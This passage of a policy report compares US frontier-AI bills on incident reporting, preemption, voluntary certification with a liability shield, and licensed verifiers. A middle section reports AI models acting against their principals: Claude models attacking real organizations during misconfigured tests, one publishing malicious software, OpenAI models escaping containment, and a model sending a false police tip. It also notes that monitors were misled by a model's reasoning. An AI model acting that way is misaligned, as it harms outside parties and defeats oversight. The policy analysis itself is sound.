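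The designs also differ in what the government can do after it receives a report. ARI would let the government open a special examination of the developer, and GAAIA would let the director of CAISI order an extra audit. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review each developer's report. It also allows emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Many reportable incidents would fall far short of that. An intermediate power to demand records or order an examination would be useful, because an incident that harms three companies can reveal a weakness that could later harm thousands.

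### The Claude test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner had built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online, and they attacked real organizations.

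The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realized its mistake. Anthropic was most worried by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that nothing around it was real. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to conceal what they had done or had goals beyond the assigned task.

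The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23 and identified three incidents on July 24, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

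Only California's law was in force at the time. The table treats every text as if it had been in force, and each model as if it were large enough to count as a frontier model. The dates are for the three incidents Anthropic identified on July 24.

| Text | Was a report due? | By when and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | If due: August 8, to the Office of Emergency Services |
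| New York and Illinois | Probably not, for the same reason | If due: July 27, to the state |
| GAAIA | Yes, if this was loss of control | August 8, to CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yes, if this was loss of control | July 27, to the Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, November | More likely, because near misses count | July 27 if the deadline is unchanged, but possibly months earlier |
| Ball | No federal duty; an incident only if loss of control caused property loss | Whatever the developer's framework promised |
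| ARI | Probably | "Promptly", to the federal government |

None of the texts would have required an emergency report, since nothing suggests an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The harm also fell far short of a catastrophe under any of the definitions. One model deleted records belonging to a real company, which might count as property loss under Ball's draft or any state law that includes such losses. Unless it does, the only frontier law in force probably did not require Anthropic to report incidents that the company itself called serious.

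Whether the House texts required a report depends on the meaning of "loss of control". A lawyer for the developer could argue that the models did what the test asked and that a person had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September, it had revised this assessment and found two forms of misalignment, in that the models had favored evidence that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. The first report would have been due in July, when the case for calling the incidents loss of control was weaker.

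The OpenAI incident is easier to classify because the company's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape containment. A definition that requires a model to break through a barrier would cover OpenAI's incident but miss Anthropic's, although both companies' models reached real systems without permission. After the OpenAI incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. That language should cover any model that acts on outside systems without authorization, whether or not it had to break through a barrier to reach them.

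The deception trigger probably does not apply, because Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. But when the company later tested some new monitors on the Mythos 5 records, the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. If the model had deceived its developer, Ball's draft would have excluded the deception because it occurred during an evaluation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not have excluded it, because that exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and these tests measured hacking. The narrower exclusion is better because a regulator would want to know about a model's unexpected deception during an unrelated test.

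Two facts favor treating the incidents as near misses under the *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The model that stopped its attack may have done so by luck rather than because a safeguard worked, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. In the Mythos 5 case, the repository's own security systems removed the malicious software after about an hour. However, it is unclear whether a worse outcome in either case would have threatened national security or public safety.

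The deadline is also uncertain. On July 23, Anthropic found records suggesting that its models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. If those records were enough for a reasonable belief, a 72-hour report was due on July 26, not July 27. Anthropic notified the affected organizations by July 27 anyway, so the earlier deadline would not have been a great burden. A report filed on July 26 would have missed the fourth incident and the later findings about misalignment, which is a good reason to require updates.

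The delay before discovery was much longer. About three months passed between the earliest of the three incidents and July 24, and about seven between the January incident and its discovery in August. Hoefer describes a similar delay in another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save 12 days, which is little compared with the months these incidents went unnoticed.

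A reporting deadline based only on when a developer discovers an incident rewards companies for not checking their records. The November "should have known" rule addresses this problem. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly and that live monitoring would have helped. Under the new rule, a prosecutor might quote that statement to argue that the deadline had passed in April or May, and other companies might then publish less candid accounts. Congress could instead require developers to keep records of what their agents do and search them on a fixed schedule, with penalties for skipping a search. A company that searched properly but missed an incident would not face a penalty for reporting it late.

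California's law and the FRONTIER Act also name only government recipients for incident reports. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic told them voluntarily, and a federal statute should require such notice.

### When state duties lapse first

The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws that impose new duties to report incidents. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to set up a federal reporting channel. Developers must ordinarily report "through the mechanism" the Under Secretary creates, so they cannot file the required reports until it exists. This gap mainly affects incidents that pose no immediate threat to life, because the 24-hour duty to tell law enforcement does not depend on the new channel.

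Most of the incidents known from 2026 were of that kind. If the bill had become law on July 1, 2026, and displaced state reporting duties the same day, the Under Secretary would have had until December 28 to open the channel. Anthropic identified all four test incidents and the false police tip before then. It would not have had to report them to any state, and no federal office would have been ready to receive a report.

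A gap of a few months in reporting would keep state officials from following up on incidents while logs were still available and employees remembered what had happened. Regulators would also miss patterns, such as similar test failures at two companies within days of each other. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report these incidents once the channel opened, since the 72-hour deadline would already have passed.

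The gap could last longer than 180 days, because the bill creates a new office that needs an appointed head, and agencies often miss congressional deadlines. ARI objects that the bill's preemption never expires, so states could not resume their role if the federal channel opened late or worked badly.

State attorneys general could face a separate delay. The July text lets them opt in to receive reports "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but it provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations. An attorney general who has not opted in also cannot sue over a missing report. If the Under Secretary never wrote the rules, states could lose both their own reports and access to the federal ones. Congress could fix this by changing "may" to "shall" and letting attorneys general opt in by letter until the rules are ready.

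Ball's draft would leave the gap open even after the first frameworks appeared, because incident reports would still have no common federal recipient or deadline. The draft would displace state "disclosure mandates", a term that could include incident reports about how developers train or test models. If courts read it that way, California could lose its reporting duty for three years. Under GAAIA, reports would go to CAISI, which already exists, so reporting might start sooner. ARI would leave a state duty in force unless the federal one is at least as protective. A federal duty to report "promptly" would not clearly be as protective as New York's 72-hour rule, so developers would need to keep filing there until the federal regulator set a deadline.

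Defenders of immediate preemption could reply that responsible developers will report anyway, as Anthropic did, and that the executive branch is already building a channel. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process. The voluntary guidance also lets developers share reports with NIST, the NSA and CISA. These measures could help, but they rely on disclosure by the companies with the most to hide, and a company that ignored them would not face the penalties of a reporting statute.

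The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quotes AVERI as asking that state laws remain until their replacements are ready, and this request points to the best solution. A bill could keep state incident-reporting duties in force until 30 days after the Under Secretary publishes a notice that the federal channel is open. To prevent an official from announcing a channel that isn't ready to receive reports, Congress should require a working secure system, published instructions and assigned staff before the notice can take effect. A state should be able to challenge a false notice in court.

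Supporters of preemption would worry that a slow agency could then leave state duties in force for years. Congress could limit the burden by letting developers send the same report to both governments and naming CAISI or CISA as the temporary federal recipient from the first day. Within 30 days of the new channel's opening, developers should also have to report any incident they learned of after enactment and had not already reported. If the federal channel later closed for lack of money or staff, the state duties should automatically resume.

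## Voluntary certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Six months before his disclosure draft, Ball proposed a different exchange, in which the law would protect developers from some lawsuits if they volunteered for private oversight. He published the plan in April 2025 as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight. Ball states in the paper that the views are his alone, but Fathom was sponsoring a similar bill in California at the time.

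### How the exchange would work

The plan relies on tort law, under which people can sue over wrongful injury or loss of property. It has five steps:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private certifying bodies, which must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a body. No developer has to take part.
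4. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
5. As long as the developer stays certified, nobody can win a tort claim against it for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

The federal version of the commission might include the director of NIST and members chosen by Congress and the president. It would judge whether an applicant could do the technical work, but Ball would not give it broad power to write rules. He wants it to license several bodies so they compete on cost and try different methods. One might specialize in open-weight models and another in startups that sell AI agents.

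The safe harbor protects a developer only from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a certified model. If a customer used the model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could not sue the developer. They could sue if the model had escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded them unprompted. The developer also loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the safe harbor does not affect claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes.

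A developer can lose its protection if its certifier withdraws the certificate because the developer broke the standards. The commission can also revoke the certifier's license for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations, and then all of that certifier's clients lose protection at once. Ball does not specify how long the other clients would have to find a new certifier, or whether people could then sue over harms that occurred while the certificates were valid.

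### Why replace these lawsuits

Ball accepts tort law for many harms involving AI but thinks it a poor way to govern misuse of such a general technology. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the criminal used a telephone. Liability also tends to depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable. Lawyers would also go after the richest company involved. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed.

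The phone company is a weaker precedent than it seems. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. That regulation is mandatory, whereas an AI developer would get similar protection by choosing to meet standards that no public agency had written.

### From regulatory markets to Fathom's marketplace

Ball credits much of the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. A company could choose its regulator and switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that regulators should not compete on how far they achieve public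 goals. The government would set those goals and check that every regulator meets them.

Ball changed both features. He made participation optional, so his plan needs a liability shield to attract developers. The private bodies would also set their own standards at first, although lawmakers could later add targets, such as a limit on the number of harmful incidents. Without public targets, a certifier could more easily compete for developers by requiring less of them.

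Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written while the Senate was considering the 2025 moratorium, returned goal-setting to government. Independent verification organizations, or IVOs, would work out how to measure whether a company had met those goals. A state could add tort protection as an incentive but would not have to.

Fathom presented this as an alternative to both preemption and a patchwork of state laws. Each state could run its own program and recognize other states' certificates, as states do with driver's licenses, and a federal agency such as NIST could later take over. States accept each other's licenses because they test for roughly the same skills, but a state with strict goals for AI would have little reason to accept a certificate from a state with lax ones.

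### What the states enacted

California came closest to adopting the full exchange. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 with a stronger shield than Ball's and became law in 2026 with almost none:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
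| January 2026 | No protection |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

The March version gave developers a defense against claims for any injury or property damage caused by a certified model, even if the developer had been grossly negligent and whether or not a customer had misused the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity discourages care and forces injured people to absorb losses that are not their fault. It also found the checks on certifiers weak, because the bill set no threshold for independence from the industry and certifiers would have audited their own independence. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify, and counted itself among them.

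California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May the sponsors had replaced the complete defense with a presumption. The bill stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios, in *Bill spotlight*, that a new version would change the type of legal protection. When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the protection. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives", according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

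Governor Newsom signed the final bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for IVOs. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That adds little to ordinary negligence law, where following industry standards already helps a defendant but doesn't settle the case. An audit could even help the victim, if it had warned the developer about the weakness that a criminal later exploited.

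A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA, the software trade group, opposed them because they would add a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly meets this objection by directing the agency, where practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept audits that companies commission for similar rules elsewhere.

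Virginia and Connecticut have gone less far. Virginia's HB 797 ordered a study of IVOs that could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check products against them, and participating companies get a mark of trust to show customers, but it mentions no protection from lawsuits. Ball's central exchange therefore remains untested in all three states.

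### A $50 million misuse

Suppose a customer uses a certified model to write software that shuts down the cooling in a company's warehouses, destroying $50 million of food and medicine. The customer has $1 million. The developer had been slow to fix a filter that missed such requests, a delay that a court would consider careless but not grossly negligent.

Without certification, the warehouse company would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss by doing so. It might fail, particularly because a criminal's decision came between the developer's mistake and the damage. If it won, the amount would depend on the state. In some states, the developer could have to pay whatever the criminal could not, which here would be $49 million. Other states limit each defendant to its share of the fault, so the developer would pay $20 million if the jury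 found it 40 percent at fault.

The table assumes the more generous rule and leaves out legal costs:

| Legal rule | From the customer | From the developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certification, victim proves negligence | $1 million | $49 million | $50 million |
| No certification, victim fails to prove it | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Ball's safe harbor | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
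| Ball's safe harbor, if the developer was grossly negligent | $1 million | $49 million | $50 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care, victim overcomes it | $1 million | $49 million | $50 million |
| SB 813, March 2025, even if the developer was grossly negligent | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| SB 813 as enacted, victim proves negligence | $1 million | $49 million | $50 million |

Under Ball's main proposal, the developer's certification would keep the warehouse company from recovering up to $49 million. The company could try to prove gross negligence, but that is much harder than proving ordinary negligence.

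Ball also suggests limiting the full safe harbor to incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. This would protect victims of larger incidents, but those harmed by smaller ones would still bear their own losses. They include the warehouse company, whose loss is a tenth of that amount.

Withdrawing the certificate after the attack might not help either, because under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened.

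Ball replies that tort law already compensates people badly. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, and that lawyers and administration take most of the rest. He also expects certification to prevent some harms.

These two points allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a victim would win a full award. If half of the award goes on costs, the right to sue is worth about *p*/2 of the loss. Victims as a group would be better off only if certification cut the risk of an attack by a fraction of more than *p*/2 below its level when developers fear lawsuits. That means a cut of more than half if victims would win every case, and more than an eighth if they would win one in four.

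Ball's case is therefore stronger where lawsuits have little chance of succeeding, which may often be true in misuse cases. But no state has run such a system, so nobody knows how much certification would reduce the risk. The calculation also compares averages, which don't help an individual company that has lost $49 million.

Ball contrasts ordinary lawsuits with the federal vaccine injury program, in which about 85 percent of the money reaches victims. Unlike that program, his plan includes no fund to compensate injured people. A drafter could add one, financed by fees on certified developers.

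### Whether certifiers would be strict

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's main safeguard against this is a rule that strips all of a certifier's clients of protection when the certifier loses its license. A careful company would then have reason to avoid a lax certifier, because another client's disaster could expose the company to lawsuits.

The rule could also have the opposite effect and draw developers to a large, lenient certifier. Suppose one certifier oversees three of the five largest developers and ignores serious violations at one of them. Revoking its license would punish two companies that had done nothing wrong and immediately expose much of the industry to lawsuits. The commission might hesitate to do that, which could make the certifier seem like the safest choice. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for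 serious misconduct. The commission would therefore need milder penalties too, such as fining the certifier or barring it from taking new clients.

Certifiers have some reason to be careful because they risk losing their reputations. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example is only partly reassuring, since the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving them.

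Money is also a problem, because few organizations can afford to investigate frontier models without the developers' help. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face's systems. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator that depends on such help has a reason not to offend the company, although this is not evidence that METR was lenient.

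SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but a company could still drop a strict certifier the following year. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Pooled funding would address this problem more directly than SB 813's fee rule.

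A certifier's staff and owners can also compromise its independence. Ball suggests making certifiers' employees sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on staff. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy up new private regulators. The commission should therefore check who owns a certifier when it applies for a license and for as long as it holds one.

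### Whether developers would join

A developer gains from joining only if the protection and other benefits are worth more than the audits cost. A safe harbor is worth little if courts rarely hold developers responsible for misuse, and the more often they do, the more it is worth to developers and the more victims lose. Drafters cannot easily limit victims' losses and attract developers at the same time, because weaker protection gives developers less reason to join. Ball concedes that some companies would probably stay out if they got only a presumption of reasonable care.

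According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the March 2025 version of SB 813 even though the bill offered a complete defense. The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed it.

Supporters reply that certification has other benefits. Ball expects a good reputation to matter to developers that sell to companies in regulated industries, and Fathom lists easier access to insurance as another benefit. These benefits are plausible for a developer whose customers are banks and hospitals, but less so for one that gives its model away and has no customers to reassure.

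A voluntary system also does nothing about a dangerous developer that declines to join. Fathom now accepts this objection for the most severe risks. In June 2026, it called for compulsory checks on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but would keep participation voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

### Combining certification with preemption

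Unlike preemption, which restricts state legislatures, Ball's safe harbor removes legal claims that injured people could otherwise bring. A state that adopted the safe harbor could still require safety frameworks, incident reports or audits. Preemption also benefits every developer the displaced laws would have covered, including careless ones, while the safe harbor benefits only developers that pass an assessment, and only while they remain certified.

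States can offer this exchange without Congress, because tort law is mostly state law. But a safe harbor in California would not necessarily protect a developer from a suit in Texas under Texas law. Ball preferred a federal version because it would apply in every state. A federal safe harbor would preempt state tort law, so victims would lose some of their ability to sue and states would lose some control over their own tort law.

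Congress could put both exchanges in one bill. GAAIA already combined preemption with licensed IVOs, but it would have required large developers to hire one, so it did not need a liability shield to persuade them to participate. Fathom (2026) welcomed GAAIA's successor, the FRONTIER Act, as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

Adding the safe harbor to Ball's October draft would be harder to justify, because that draft limits new state rules and relies on tort law instead. If Congress also blocked tort claims over misuse, the warehouse company might have no state rule to protect it and no way to sue the developer.

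The two exchanges would work better together if each covered different risks. Congress could require disclosure and outside checks for catastrophic risks, and preempt state rules only on those subjects. For ordinary injuries and property damage, certification could remain voluntary, and certified developers could be presumed to have taken reasonable care instead of being immune from lawsuits. The warehouse company could still recover its $49 million by proving that the developer had neglected the filter, provided the bill's savings clause preserved that claim.

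## Compulsory checks by licensed verifiers

A developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme, so Illinois, both House texts and ARI's blueprint make outside checks compulsory. These checks can test whether a developer follows its own safety framework (compliance) and whether that framework is good enough (adequacy). If a model scored just under xAI's old dishonesty limit of 1 in 2, a compliance auditor would report that the company had complied, and only someone judging adequacy could object to the limit itself.

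### Illinois and the House texts

Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor must have "demonstrated competence". Bullock, who quotes this statutory wording, considers it too vague to guarantee a working system, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to fill in the details.

IAPP's *A View from DC* noted that GAAIA would have greatly expanded the Illinois requirement. Under section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft, large developers would have had to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI, first within a year of enactment and then every six months. The verifier would have checked both compliance and adequacy. To get a license, it would have had to show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods for CAISI to approve. The section would have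 expired three years after enactment, so the checks might have run for only two years.

The FRONTIER Act separates the two checks. Large developers would hire an auditor, who would not need a license, to check compliance each year. The wording of this requirement closely follows Illinois's. Very large developers, of which the Canary Institute expects about five, would also hire a licensed verifier to judge adequacy. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

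GAAIA's deadline would have applied even if CAISI had not yet licensed anyone. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by starting the adequacy duty a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for clients. But if the Under Secretary never licensed one, adequacy checks would never begin, and states still could not impose their own.

Funding makes that more likely. GAAIA would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI could also have charged verifiers for licenses. The July text of the FRONTIER Act authorizes no funding for the licensing office, and its only fees cover the cost of registering large developers. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for this.

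### What verifiers can see

Under both House texts, a developer must give a licensed verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. GAAIA would have let developers impose "access limitations" if they were narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The House text of the FRONTIER Act drops that phrase and allows only reasonable security and confidentiality rules. The verifier must describe any serious restriction in its report, and a developer that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

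Compliance auditors get weaker terms, since a developer may stop them from copying documents or taking notes and may make them work on its premises. One clause of the bill gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of the compliance report, while another appears to require an unredacted one. Congress should keep the second clause, because an official can't judge whether a redaction is justified without reading the redacted text.

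The November revisions cover access and the government's assignment of verifiers. The bill will have to specify whether an assigned verifier replaces the one the developer chose or works alongside it, and who pays.

It is also unclear how much testing verifiers must do themselves. Fathom compares GAAIA's verification to an independent crash test, in which the verifier tests the model with its own tools. Section 112 allows this but does not expressly require it, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. A verifier could propose to rely mostly on the developer's test results, and the licensing office would have to decide whether to accept that. Adding a sentence that requires verifiers to run some of their own tests would make this clear.

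Employees may know about problems that a verifier never thinks to ask about. ARI would protect whistleblowers by law and let their reports trigger a special examination. In July, ARI criticized the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Who may judge adequacy

ARI would let only the government judge adequacy. It considers this a policy decision because the answer also shapes what the next federal standards should require. Private verifiers could eventually check compliance, since that only requires comparing a developer's conduct with a fixed, published standard.

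The FRONTIER Act has private verifiers judge adequacy. Daniel King defends this choice in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, arguing that capabilities and best practices change too quickly for Congress to write detailed technical standards into law. That is a good argument against putting test scores in a statute, but a weaker one against ARI's plan, in which a regulator would set the standards and update them regularly, although regulators can be slow too.

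Who judges adequacy matters more because both House texts define safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and sees a 5 percent chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could halve the risk, because the definition includes no test of whether the developer took cheap precautions, and Congress should add one.

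The verifier would also have to decide how to estimate the benefits. Ball and Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that how much AI risk to accept is a national question. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that decision to a private firm the developer selects, although the Under Secretary would approve the firm's methods and set minimum requirements for assessments. Two developers with the same safeguards could get opposite verdicts from different verifiers. A federal standard for weighing risks and benefits would make that less likely while letting verifiers choose their own tests.

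### ARI's three phases

ARI starts from the view that no healthy market for verification exists yet and that one may never develop. Its plan therefore begins with federal examiners and brings in private ones gradually:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer. The developer chooses the verifier.
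3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer for each type of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Each type of risk would move through the phases separately, and only after an official such as the Commerce Secretary certified that enough accredited verifiers existed. For example, checks for cyberattack risks could reach phase two while the government still did all the checks for manipulation risks. The government would keep doing some examinations of every type in all three phases, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the verifiers' work.

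In the government examinations, one team would test the models and another would study the company's safety practices. The first team might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, and the second might find that the company had skipped its own tests.

ARI expects the government to run short of examiners rather than expertise. If the plan covered five developers and five types of risk, phase one would need 25 federal examinations per cycle. Phase two would add 25 private ones. In phase three, private verifiers could do as many as 50, and the government would do only its retained share. Demand on federal staff would therefore be heaviest at the start, when the regulator had the least experience. ARI suggests borrowing the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

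The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, relies on private verifiers appearing once the law requires developers to hire them. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on how many verifiers there were and whether they were really independent. The bill provides no federal examiners to do the work if few verifiers appear.

### Auditors whose clients pay them

Bullock's main objection to Illinois's system is that developers hire and pay their own auditors, so auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Auditors that ask hard questions lose business, and audits eventually become a formality. Only the possibility of a lawsuit after something went wrong would discourage developers from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor.

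Bullock argues from incentives and gives no data on how often auditors behave this way. ARI claims that regulatory history is full of similar failures but names none. Two familiar examples come from finance. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it. Before the 2008 crisis, banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. These cases show that the danger is real, but people remember them because they ended badly, so they don't show how common it is.

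A compliance check resembles a company audit, because both compare records with a standard. An adequacy check is more like a credit rating, because the verifier must predict how well safeguards will work. A slightly generous prediction is hard to prove wrong, so the developer's influence over the verifier matters more in adequacy checks. The FRONTIER Act has its protections the wrong way round, because it bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and from taking fees that depend on the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for adequacy verifiers to the Under Secretary.

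| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | Revenue cap and rotation | Verifier's liability for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIA | Developer | Not specified, presumably the developer | Left to CAISI | Only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance | Developer | Developer | None | No special protection |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy | Developer | Not specified, presumably the developer | Left to the Under Secretary | As in GAAIA |
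| ARI, phase two | Developer, with a separate government examination | Developers, through a government-run fund | Both | Some protection possible |
| ARI, phase three | Developer chooses one and the government the other | Developers, through the fund | Both | Little or no protection |

Licensing partly addresses Bullock's objection. He thought GAAIA's system could work because CAISI could set minimum requirements for audits and write rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier that fell below those requirements would risk its license. But developers could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier, and would have good reason to.

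A payment fund doesn't fix this if the developer still chooses the verifier, because the developer then decides who gets paid. ARI's revenue cap would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, so losing a client would hurt less. But a verifier could still attract many clients by being lenient with all of them. Rotation would end close relationships between verifiers and developers, though a verifier might still be lenient with one developer to win the next as a client.

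The cap and rotation could also conflict in such a small market. Suppose each verifier specializes in one type of risk, charges every client the same and has no other income. If five developers each needed two verifiers per type of risk, there would be ten jobs of each type. Under a 25 percent cap, every verifier would need at least four clients, so the market could support only two verifiers for each type of risk. Both would examine all five developers, and no other verifier would be available to rotate in. Verifiers that covered several types of risk or had other customers would ease the problem. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but the cap may have to start high.

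Government assignment addresses Bullock's objection most directly, because an assigned verifier doesn't need to please the developer to get work. ARI's proposal also calls for comparing the two examinations and investigating any marked difference. The developer's chosen verifier would then know that someone else was checking the same safeguards, and could lose its accreditation if the regulator found bad faith. The comparison would work best if neither verifier could see the other's findings before filing its own.

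ARI models its supervision of verifiers on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect company auditors. American companies still choose and pay their auditors under that system. ARI's proposal would go further by assigning some of the verifiers.

The FRONTIER Act allows a weaker version of this comparison. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but the bill does not clearly let the Under Secretary choose who does it. Congress could require such an assessment every year or two, by a verifier the government picks. Because there are about five very large developers, this would cost much less than a full system of federal examiners.

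#### The verifier's own liability

Both House texts weaken the one restraint that Bullock saw in Illinois. If a catastrophe occurs, victims cannot sue a licensed verifier unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and they must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier deliberately ignored a flaw and a model then caused $2 billion in damage to a power grid without injuring anyone, the grid's owners could recover nothing from the verifier.

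Some protection from liability may be justified, because a verifier with $20 million in annual revenue could not pay for damage on that scale and might struggle to buy insurance, which could keep good firms out of the market. ARI accepts limited protection while the government examines the same risks, but would withdraw it as the public comes to depend mainly on private verifiers. That principle is sensible, but full liability could drive small verifiers away just when ARI's plan needs them most. Congress could instead make verifiers liable for negligence up to a multiple of their fees, which would give them a financial reason to be careful without putting the firm's survival at risk in every engagement.

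Verifiers would also risk losing their licenses. Under GAAIA, CAISI would have had to revoke a verifier's license if models it had checked turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An honest verifier could have lost its license because a client ignored its advice. The FRONTIER Act adds an exception for a verifier that identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, if the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also encourage long lists of minor recommendations, so the Under Secretary should require verifiers to rank problems by severity.

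### When a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate

Bullock also faulted the GAAIA draft for not clearly requiring developers to act on a verifier's recommendations, though CAISI could have penalized them for failing to hire a verifier or give it access. The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves most of this gap open.

Suppose a verifier reports on March 1 that a developer's filters miss 30 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. By March 15, the developer must tell the verifier how it has responded or plans to respond. The verifier has until March 22 to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion and publish a summary of the findings.

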